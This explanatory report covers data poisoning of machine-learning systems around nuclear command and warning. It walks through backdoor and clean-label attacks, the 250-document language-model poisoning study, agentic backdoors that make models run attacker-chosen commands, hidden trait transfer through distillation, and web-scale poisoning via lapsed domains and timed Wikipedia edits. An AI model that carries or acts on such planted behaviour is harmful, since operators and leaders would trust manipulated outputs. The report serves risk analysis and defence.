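# Data Poisoning in Nuclear-Related AI: How It Happens and How to Prevent It

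## Data poisoning and the uses of AI around nuclear weapons

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An attacker adds, alters or relabels some of the training examples so that the finished system fails in a way the attacker chose. Computer security researchers have studied the technique since at least the mid-2000s, mostly on everyday software such as spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots.

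Data poisoning has become a concern in nuclear policy because armed forces are bringing machine learning into the systems around nuclear weapons. The core of these systems is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the satellites, radars, computers and radio links that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. The wider group of systems around NC3 includes intelligence and decision-support software, which analyses information or suggests options to a human who decides. Civil nuclear plants use machine learning too. If someone tampered with a model's training data in any of these settings, the people relying on it might notice nothing odd in its everyday behaviour.

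### How a model learns, and who can touch the data

People write the instructions in a conventional program, but a machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, that nobody sets by hand. The cyber-policy scholar Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, divides a model's operation into two phases. In training, a computer processes a large set of examples and adjusts the parameters until they capture the patterns in the examples. In inference, the model applies those parameters to new inputs.

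In simplified terms, a computer training a model to sort pictures takes a picture with its label, say "lorry", and works out the model's guess. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between the guess and the label into a number, which is large when the guess is badly wrong. The computer then slightly adjusts each parameter to make that number smaller and moves on to the next picture, perhaps millions of times. The procedure doesn't check whether the label is right or who supplied the picture.

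Lin regards training on examples as just another way of programming a computer. If so, whoever supplies the examples writes part of the program. The result is very hard to check, because all the knowledge in an advanced model is stored in a vast set of numbers, and Lin notes that people generally cannot recover comprehensible rules from them. A reviewer might find a line that a saboteur altered in ordinary source code, but altered training data leaves only parameters that differ a little from what they would otherwise have been.

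Many people handle data before it reaches a model, which gives attackers several chances to poison it. If the developer collects material from places where anyone can publish, such as the open web, an outsider can plant bad data without breaking into any system. Labelling is often contract work, so a supplier or a single dishonest annotator can attach wrong labels to genuine pictures. Stored datasets may sit on a server for years, and an insider with write access can swap files after the checks are over. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specialised dataset, is also vulnerable because a handful of planted examples makes up a larger share of a small dataset. Developers also retrain their models as the world changes, which gives attackers all of these opportunities again.

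A developer's exposure to poisoning also depends on how much of the work it hands to others. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes developers who control the training themselves but take their data from outside repositories that an attacker may have accessed. Some of these developers also fine-tune a model downloaded from a source they cannot vouch for. Others lack the computing power to train a model and outsource all the training to a third party. Their only safeguard is to check the returned model's accuracy on data they held back.

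Keeping a military model secret gives limited protection against poisoning. An attacker who cannot see the model can collect similar data, train a substitute model, and design the poison against that. Cinà and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, attacks designed this way are highly likely to work on the real target. The attacker still has to get the poisoned examples into the training data, which may be the harder part if the dataset is classified.

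### What the attacker wants

Suppose an air force is training a model to classify vehicles in overhead photographs as missile launchers or ordinary lorries.

An attacker might want to degrade a model's performance in general. Swapping a large number of labels at random, so that launchers are labelled "lorry" and lorries are labelled "launcher", would tend to do this. But developers measure accuracy, so they would probably notice and then either discard the model or look for the cause.

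In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to be wrong only about particular inputs. For example, they might mislabel pictures of one new type of launcher so that the trained model misses that type but recognises all the others.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a pattern or an object. In the invented case, the attacker plants photographs of launchers with a yellow square painted on the roof and labels them all "lorry". The model learns to associate yellow squares strongly with lorries. Anyone can then hide a launcher from the model by painting the square on it, while the model still detects launchers without the square. The attacker can therefore choose when the failure happens, even long after training has ended.

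Clean-label poisoning disguises the planted examples by keeping a correct-looking label on each one. An attacker can use it to cause a chosen error or to plant a backdoor. In the invented case, the attacker would submit photographs of real lorries with the yellow square on their roofs, labelled "lorry". A reviewer who compares the pictures with their labels would find no mistake, but the model may still learn to treat the square as a sign of a lorry.

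Security specialists distinguish attacks on a system's availability, which stop it from working, from attacks on its integrity, which let something go undetected while the system otherwise runs normally. General degradation is an availability attack, while backdoors and most errors chosen by the attacker are integrity attacks. Integrity attacks are arguably worse for a warning system because its operators continue to trust it.

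### The attack as a nested optimisation

Cinà and colleagues put these attacks into a single mathematical form, a bilevel program, which means one optimisation problem nested inside another. In simplified notation, let D be the clean training data, P the planted examples, θ the model's parameters and L the training loss. The developer cannot tell which examples are which and trains on all of them together:

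θ(P) = the value of θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

The attacker anticipates this and chooses the planted examples to serve an objective A:

choose P, within the permitted changes, to maximise A(θ(P))

The permitted changes depend on how many examples the attacker can plant and how much each can differ from a normal-looking one. Only A varies with the attacker's aim. If the aim is to degrade the model generally, A is the model's loss on clean data. If the aim is to cause a chosen error, A is high when the model gives the selected inputs the attacker's labels. If the aim is to plant a backdoor, A is high when the model gives inputs with the trigger the attacker's label and still labels clean inputs correctly.

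A toy case with a single parameter makes the mechanism visible. Imagine a program that learns the normal reading of a sensor. If the loss is the squared error, the best parameter value is simply the average of the training readings. Let the honest readings average 10, and let the attacker plant readings of value x that make up a share p of the data. This share is the poisoning rate. Then

θ(P) = (1 − p) × 10 + p × x

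With p = 0.1 and x = 30, the program learns that 12 is normal. The developer made no error in the training, and correctly minimising the loss produced the result the attacker wanted. A larger x would do more damage, until a planted reading looked so absurd that somebody deleted it.

Because the toy model has only one parameter, any poison shifts every answer it gives. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, so it can fit both the clean and the planted examples. Minimising the loss over both sets then produces a model that classifies ordinary lorries and launchers correctly but gives the attacker's chosen output for images with yellow squares. Solving the nested problem exactly would take a great deal of computation, because each candidate P requires training the model afresh, so practical attacks use approximations or simple recipes such as a fixed trigger. A small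 amount of poison can be enough, as in one experiment with language models where 250 documents sufficed.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. An attacker wants both to be high.

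Suppose a clean version of the vehicle model classifies 9,700 of 10,000 test photographs correctly and a backdoored version classifies 9,690 correctly. The gap is a tenth of a percentage point, and two training runs on clean data can differ by that much. When the yellow square is added to 200 photographs of launchers, the backdoored model labels 196 of them "lorry", an attack success rate of 98%. The developer sees only the accuracy figures, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

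More testing of the same kind barely helps. If the trigger appears by chance in a fraction q of ordinary inputs, the probability that n random tests include it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, 10,000 tests give a probability of about 1%. Even if a test did include the trigger, the developer would see one more mistake among some 300 others and have little reason to single it out. A developer who outsources training is left with an accuracy check that has the same weakness.

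Bad outputs can also be especially hard to recognise in warning systems. Lin cites the adage "garbage in, garbage out" and adds that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against some ground truth. Missile tests provide plenty of ground truth about single launches, but no recording exists of a large nuclear attack. Developers therefore have to simulate the case that matters most, and their tests can be no better than the simulation.

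### Poisoning and the deception of a finished model

An adversary can also feed false inputs to a trained model without touching its training data. Examples include decoys, fake radar returns, and misleading documents that a system retrieves while answering. These inputs don't change the model's parameters, so the model works normally again once they are removed. Poisoning leaves the fault in the parameters and in every copy of the model, and the surest remedy is to retrain it on cleaned data. Backdoors need both stages, since the attacker plants the behaviour during training and later triggers it with an input.

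In *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) warns that AI-driven systems that allies share could spread false alarms if adversaries "have poisoned training data or can manipulate shared data streams". These two dangers need different defences. Checking against an independent sensor may expose a false input when it arrives, but it helps much less if the model that reads every sensor feed is corrupted.

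In November 1979, someone inadvertently loaded a training tape into an operational American nuclear warning computer, causing a famous false alarm. This was an input problem, although the term "training tape" can suggest otherwise. The tape was meant for exercises, and the computer received it as if it were live data and learned nothing from it. Lin thinks an AI integrating all the warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains whatever the sensors would show in one.

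The 1979 computer ran older, rule-based software, in which engineers write the conditions themselves. A hypothetical rule might alert the operator if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness and climbs for a certain number of seconds. Such software does not learn from data, so it has no training data to poison. False inputs can still fool it, and an intruder can still alter its code. Corrupted records of past launches could also mislead engineers who use them to choose the thresholds, but a person chooses each number and another person can check it.

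Calling a system "deterministic" or an "expert system" does not establish whether it can be poisoned. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, classes rule-based programs as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. It adds that security planners have historically preferred systems with transparent and verifiable reasoning. Determinism on its own gives no protection against poisoning, because a neural network with frozen parameters can also be deterministic, and if it has a backdoor, the same triggering input will activate it every time. The primer is also inconsistent about expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement, listing them as deterministic but elsewhere describing them as using machine learning and improving with experience.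 Such systems are exposed to data poisoning if they update themselves from data, but not if they use only hand-written rules. Anyone assessing a nuclear system would do better to check whether any component gets its behaviour from data than to rely on these labels.

### Where AI appears in the nuclear enterprise

AI is attractive here mostly because of its speed. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile attack and only a few minutes for some submarine-launched and regional missiles. In that time the system has to detect the launch, rule out a false alarm and bring the president and advisers together.

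Published accounts differ on how far AI has already entered this process. Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any specific nation used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. A few months later, Mishra and Reiner described a range of uses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among the uses already under way across the nuclear enterprise. The accounts probably differ partly because nuclear commanders use a great deal of general military software, which one author may count as nuclear and another may not. Almost all the detailed evidence concerns the United States.

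| Use | Does it learn from data? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a missile launch | Mostly no; rule-based | Good, in general terms |
| Filtering out false missile tracks | Yes | Official account of development; service status unclear |
| Sensor fusion (Pathfinder) | Reportedly yes | Trade press from 2021 |
| Intelligence analysis | Yes | Good for the military at large, thin for nuclear uses |
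| Predictive maintenance | Yes | General statements |
| Decision support | It would | Statements of intent and a request to industry |

Automated launch detection is much older than modern machine learning. Hays traces it to the air-defence computers of the 1950s, and by the 1970s American warning satellites could detect a missile's infrared signature automatically. Mishra and Reiner, relying on a 2024 paper from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describe today's systems as rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the information to human operators for validation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) similarly describes semi-automated systems whose output people must interpret. Basic launch detection therefore seems to be largely out of a poisoner's reach.

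Missile warning may now include a layer of machine learning. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official US Space Force article, describes a machine-learning filter for false missile tracks. Space Force staff were following more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The filter uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify the event as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events.

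That is a strong result on clean data, though the article does not give the ratio of real to false tracks in the trial. At the usual ratio, only about 80 of the 100,000 tracks would have been real, and a system that misses a few per cent of real tracks could still get all 80 right. The trial also would not have revealed a backdoor whose trigger did not appear in it.

The harm that poisoned data could do depends partly on whether the filter removes doubtful tracks or only flags them. Sodders says the filter is meant to reduce the number of false events that operators see. John Stengel, a director at the contractor Northrop Grumman, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would flag a doubtful track and still present it to an operator for the decision. A corrupted filter that removes tracks could hide a missile from operators entirely, while one that only flags them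 could at worst encourage a tired operator to dismiss a real missile.

Misleading data could enter the filter's training set in two ways. The algorithms draw on operational data logs, so a false input that once deceived the sensors could later become training data if nobody has caught it. Stengel also said that when foreign militaries field new weapons, the developers add them to the training scenarios, and those militaries decide what their test flights look like. Both routes are theoretical, and neither account mentions anyone trying to use them. The Space Force expected to accept the filter for operations by early 2025. Agahi, writing in November 2026, mentions only the development work, so the filter's present status is unclear.

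Sensor fusion combines many feeds into a single picture. The best-known example is Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. According to Mishra and Reiner, Pathfinder helps operators assess threats faster by merging data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to sit in separate systems. Their source, a trade-press article from March 2021, is decent evidence that the tool existed then, but it contains little information about how developers train it or what it does now.

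In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for software to identify space and missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software should combine live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds. Its alerts, each with a confidence score, could go to an analyst, to a human supervising an automated process, or directly into an automated workflow. The request concerns missile defence broadly, and it does not show that such a system is in use. The unit also complained that the models of threats in existing tools are hard to keep current. Fixing that would probably require more frequent updates, so people would have to check new data more often.

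AI is most clearly in use in intelligence analysis, although its link to nuclear weapons is loosest there. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in surveillance imagery, is a well-documented military example with no specifically nuclear role. Mishra and Reiner describe image recognition that monitors mobile missile launchers and submarines, and language software that searches diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. They write that the language software "could be and often" is in use, which leaves the extent of its use unclear. Poisoned data in such a tool would matter even if no nuclear command owned it, because leaders in a nuclear crisis would be reading the same intelligence.

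Predictive maintenance uses records of past failures to estimate which part will fail next. Mishra and Reiner include it among existing uses of AI in NC3, while Lin says only that AI may well be helpful for it. Neither names a particular system. A poisoned maintenance model might let a worn component stay in place, which could eventually take a missile or a radio link out of service. It would not by itself produce a false warning of attack.

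The most important evidence on decision support is what US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, has said about its intentions. In its fullest statement, given to the Senate in March 2025, its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said AI would remain under human authority, with a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. He also spoke of bridging a gap toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that much of the adoption still lay ahead. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

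Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has kept to this position but puts more emphasis on integration. In *STRATCOM*, a report from the command's annual Deterrence Symposium, Salem says Correll listed AI and autonomous systems among the things the Pentagon is integrating while it modernises NC3 and maintains a credible deterrent. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he argues for coordinating autonomous systems with human control and for protecting the integrity of the information behind operational decisions. His point about integrity is more relevant to poisoning than the pledge to keep a human in the loop. Lin observes that a fully automated chain, from the sensors to a confident recommendation, would technically satisfy the pledge as long as a human leader made the final choice. That leader would have only the information the chain supplied, so if someone had poisoned a model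 early in the chain, the leader would be relying on information the attacker had manipulated.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning a nuclear-related AI system. Hays describes it only as something adversaries might do. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because governments keep such systems secret and a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. Poisoning has happened outside the nuclear field. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who corrupted Google's image search by tagging pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers". Both cases came to light because the corrupted output was public.

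## An experiment in which 250 documents corrupted language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a simple backdoor, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Researchers had long assumed instead that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, often put at 0.1%, to change how a model behaves. On that assumption, large models are the hardest to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to plant more documents to reach the same share.

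The team published the study in October 2025. Its members came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute in London and OATML, a machine-learning group at the University of Oxford. They tested a low-stakes hidden behaviour in experimental models, and the study did not involve weapons. The study matters here because a military language tool may well begin as a general model that a company trained on enormous amounts of public text.

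### How the team poisoned 72 models

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In the later stages, called post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations and teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

Souly and colleagues pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The smallest models trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations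 three times with different random starting points, producing 72 models.

Every poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally unless the trigger appeared, and then to produce gibberish. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many behaviours that are more harmful show up only after further training.

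They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is. If the tokens in a text have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing at random among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The team took 300 clean excerpts, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

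### The results by model size

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The table combines the study's figures with data from the charts in Anthropic's own account of it, and the fourth column shows what the older 0.1% assumption would have required.

| Model (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Rise in perplexity late in training, 250 documents |
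|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 | 400 to 500 |

The effect on the smallest model was roughly half that on the others, so "near-constant" is an approximation. But the larger models showed no sign of being harder to poison. With 500 documents, the rises for the four sizes were close together, between about 355 and 460.

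The timing of the effect is even better evidence. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, text generated after the trigger stayed coherent until the model had trained on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, then quickly became incoherent. The count was nearly the same in runs with 250 and 500 poisoned documents, although the models in the 500-document runs had by then trained on only about half as much clean text.

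Model size and training data grew together in the main experiment. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out a real diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual text help to rule this out for the two smaller models, since the backdoor again appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. The team did not repeat that check at 7 or 13 billion parameters. However, they resumed training Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a different backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

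### Why a fixed number changes the risk

The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For a model with M parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter, the poisoning rate an attacker needs is

420,000 / (20 × M) = 21,000 / M

Doubling the size of the model halves this rate, whereas under the fixed-percentage assumption the rate stays at 0.1% and the number of documents doubles. To poison a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, an attacker would need about 12 million documents under that assumption, but only 250 if the number stays constant, or about one token in every 48 million. Nobody has run this experiment on a model that large, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models.

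The older studies' measurements were not wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the gibberish attack in 2024, poisoned 0.1% of the training data and trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Every model's training data therefore had the same number of poisoned documents as well as the same percentage, so the results could not show which of the two mattered.

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, which is probably why the number of poisoned documents matters. Adding more clean text gives the model little that contradicts what it learned from the poison. General degradation works differently because the poison and the clean data affect the same behaviour. In the earlier sensor example, planted readings of x at a poisoning rate of p shift the learned value from the honest average of 10 by p × (x − 10), and the squared error on normal readings increases by the square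 of that shift. Halving the poisoning rate therefore cuts the added error to a quarter, however many planted readings there are.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that this quadratic pattern is the usual one when the loss varies smoothly with the poisoning rate. In their experiments with real language models, the harm to clean performance also scaled as a power of the poisoning rate, but the exponent was not a whole number. The percentage of training data that is poisoned therefore still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model generally worse, though apparently not to one who wants a simple backdoor.

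### The same pattern in fine-tuning, with exceptions

Souly and colleagues repeated the test on fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. A formula they fitted to the results makes the point precisely. With n examples in the dataset and b of them poisoned,

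attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

According to the fitted formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried.

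More demanding behaviours need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to give a software agent (a model that operates other programs) a hidden habit of misusing its tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their share of the data. Complicated triggers also raise the number needed. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), a backdoor that required ten separate strings to appear together usually failed even with 10,000 poisoned examples.

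Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the name "Michael" appeared. The model never did so after training on those examples alone, but it did 72% of the time when they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task without the name.

Their explanation is a matter of simple algebra. Suppose the model gives a weight to the task and a weight to the trigger, and adds them to decide whether to speak German. Every poisoned example contains both, so training fixes only the sum:

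w(task) + w(trigger) = 1

A model trained only on poisoned examples can learn to produce German by giving all the weight to the task and none to the trigger. Clean examples contain the same task but no German, which forces w(task) towards 0 and leaves w(trigger) near 1. Unrelated clean data does not provide this contrast, and it weakened the backdoor in the paper's tests. A developer who checks a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

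### Does the backdoor survive later training?

A backdoor planted in pretraining matters little if the developer's later training erases it. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor. In one test, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the extra training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly reduced these errors, which could reveal the backdoor, but left much of the backdoor in place.

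Targeted correction worked far better. The team simulated safety training by showing the poisoned models German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy for the defender because the corrective examples targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, which a real developer would not know.

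Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a harder test. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training, including safety data and reinforcement learning, to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a command the attacker chose. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Accuracy on ordinary tasks did not reveal this behaviour.

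These figures come from experiments with far more than 250 poisoned documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 short documents. When the researchers used only 2,500, with a different and weaker trigger, the success rate in a single run was 1.4%. Because they kept the amount of training text constant, their results, like those of the earlier studies, cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage. The results do show that clean post-training does not always remove a backdoor. None of these experiments showed that a backdoor made from 250 documents survives a full modern training process.

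For a subtler behaviour, model size had the opposite effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. A poisoning rate of 0.1% raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the chosen company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean instruction training then reduced the gap between this model and an unpoisoned one from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

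The trigger may explain why the results differ from those of the agent experiment. Post-training on ordinary conversations has many chances to adjust a general preference, but hardly any to change a response that only a particular phrase sets off. This explanation is a guess, since the two teams also used different models, data and measures. If it is right, the attacks most likely to survive post-training are also the hardest to find by testing.

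### Poison in text that other models wrote

Developers now train many models partly on the output of other models. In this process, called distillation, a "teacher" model writes examples and a "student" model learns to imitate them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can pick up traits the examples never mention. The researchers instructed a teacher to prefer owls, had it write only lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher tended to give harmful answers, about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions became harmful too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

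This worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model or a closely matched one. A backdoor can partly transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student on unrelated text from a backdoored teacher. The student then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that the teacher and student models need not share a base model. Teachers told to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, gave brief answers to general questions, and the researchers deleted every answer that mentioned the target. Students from several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still came to favour it. The effect persisted after filtering and even after another model rewrote every answer. In this attack, success depended on the percentage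 of poisoned examples rather than their number, as 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned text, so the attack suits someone who supplies a whole dataset better than someone who slips a few documents into a large one.

An attacker might also supply the teacher model. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers a case in which someone publishes a backdoored model on an open platform and others use it to train their own. A defence contractor that distilled a larger public model into a small one for a secure network would be exposed to this attack, even if its staff had read every training example.

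### From gibberish to a military judgement

The 250 documents taught the models to produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour a model can learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result therefore does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model. An attacker interested in nuclear decisions would probably want something harder to notice, such as an intelligence assistant that plays down signs of mobilisation by one particular country.

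The closest evidence for an error of that kind comes from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a popular training dataset by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The attack needed no trigger, and the false text was fluent enough to pass for genuine. The poisoned share was about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

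A false medical claim is still easier to plant than a bias in weighing evidence, because many documents can repeat the same claim, whereas an assessment of mobilisation depends on combining reports that differ every time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since they planted only a fixed command and did not show that behaviour adapted to each situation would last as well. However, their most effective trigger was ordinary text that occurred naturally in the target's own work, a worrying finding that also applies to intelligence tools. The equivalent there might be the name of a missile or a base, which analysts would type themselves.

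Poisoned documents are easier to find in a small, curated dataset, because an attack needs about the same number of them whatever the dataset's size. If an agency fine-tunes a model on 10,000 vetted documents and 250 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 92% chance of reading at least one poisoned document. In the training set of the 13-billion-parameter model, the same reviewer's chance is roughly one in 10,000, assuming documents of about 1,000 tokens each. But if 50 poisoned examples are enough, as they nearly were for GPT-3.5, the chance in the vetted set drops to 39%.

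A reviewer who opens a poisoned document may also fail to recognise it, because a plausible false claim doesn't stand out the way random tokens do. Developers commonly improve the quality of training text by having a model rewrite it. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish poison but keeps about two-thirds of planted false claims. An agency that curates only its own fine-tuning data also inherits any poison that the base model's supplier let into the training data.

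Souly and colleagues counted documents that were already in the training set. An outside attacker must first get them there, and if only a fraction s of the planted documents survives collection and filtering, the attacker must plant 250/s of them. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training set, more than the number required, was always the main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

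An outsider who cannot see the training set would not know how much poison to use either. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, 80% success took between 20 and 90 poisoned examples, depending on the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each example changes the model's parameters. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the make-up of the clean data also matters. To be safe, the attacker could plant far more than necessary, but that would raise the risk of discovery. Hu and colleagues took roughly this approach. Their attack used no knowledge of the model's design or later training, and it succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

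The attacker also could not easily check whether the backdoor worked. Testing it means giving the finished model the trigger and observing its output, which is hard if the model runs on a classified network. In the *SilentCall* experiments, runs with close to the minimum number of poisoned examples succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, and no one could tell which from the training loss.

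## The open web as a route into military language models

Most research on poisoning assumes the bad data is already in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could get it there without guessing which parts of the web a developer would collect. They found two routes that don't require breaking into a computer, one through published lists of links and one through Wikipedia.

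### Pictures that change behind a link

The largest collections of captioned pictures are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, pairs five billion addresses with captions, and the pictures themselves would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright deter the lists' maintainers from distributing the pictures, so each developer downloads them separately. A developer who downloads a picture in 2023 gets whatever is at its address then, even if the content has changed since the maintainer collected it in, say, 2021.

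Whoever controls a web address when a developer downloads from it decides what the developer receives. Carlini and colleagues focused on lapsed domain names, which anyone can register once the old owner stops paying. At mid-2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections with hundreds of millions of pictures each. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. The team bought a few lapsed domains for each of the ten datasets they studied, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

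An attacker using this route can replace a picture but not its caption, so the planted picture has to work with a caption already on the list. To test whether this was enough, the team swapped 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The prices and percentages reflect the web as it was in 2022 and 2023. The maintainers of six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether an image has been changed. Three newer datasets were released without hashes, even after the team had publicised the problem.

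### Edits timed to a Wikipedia copy

Wikipedia matters more for language models. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a larger text collection. The site forbids developers to crawl its live pages and instead offers them complete copies at regular intervals. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, which protects readers, but a false edit that is live when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently.

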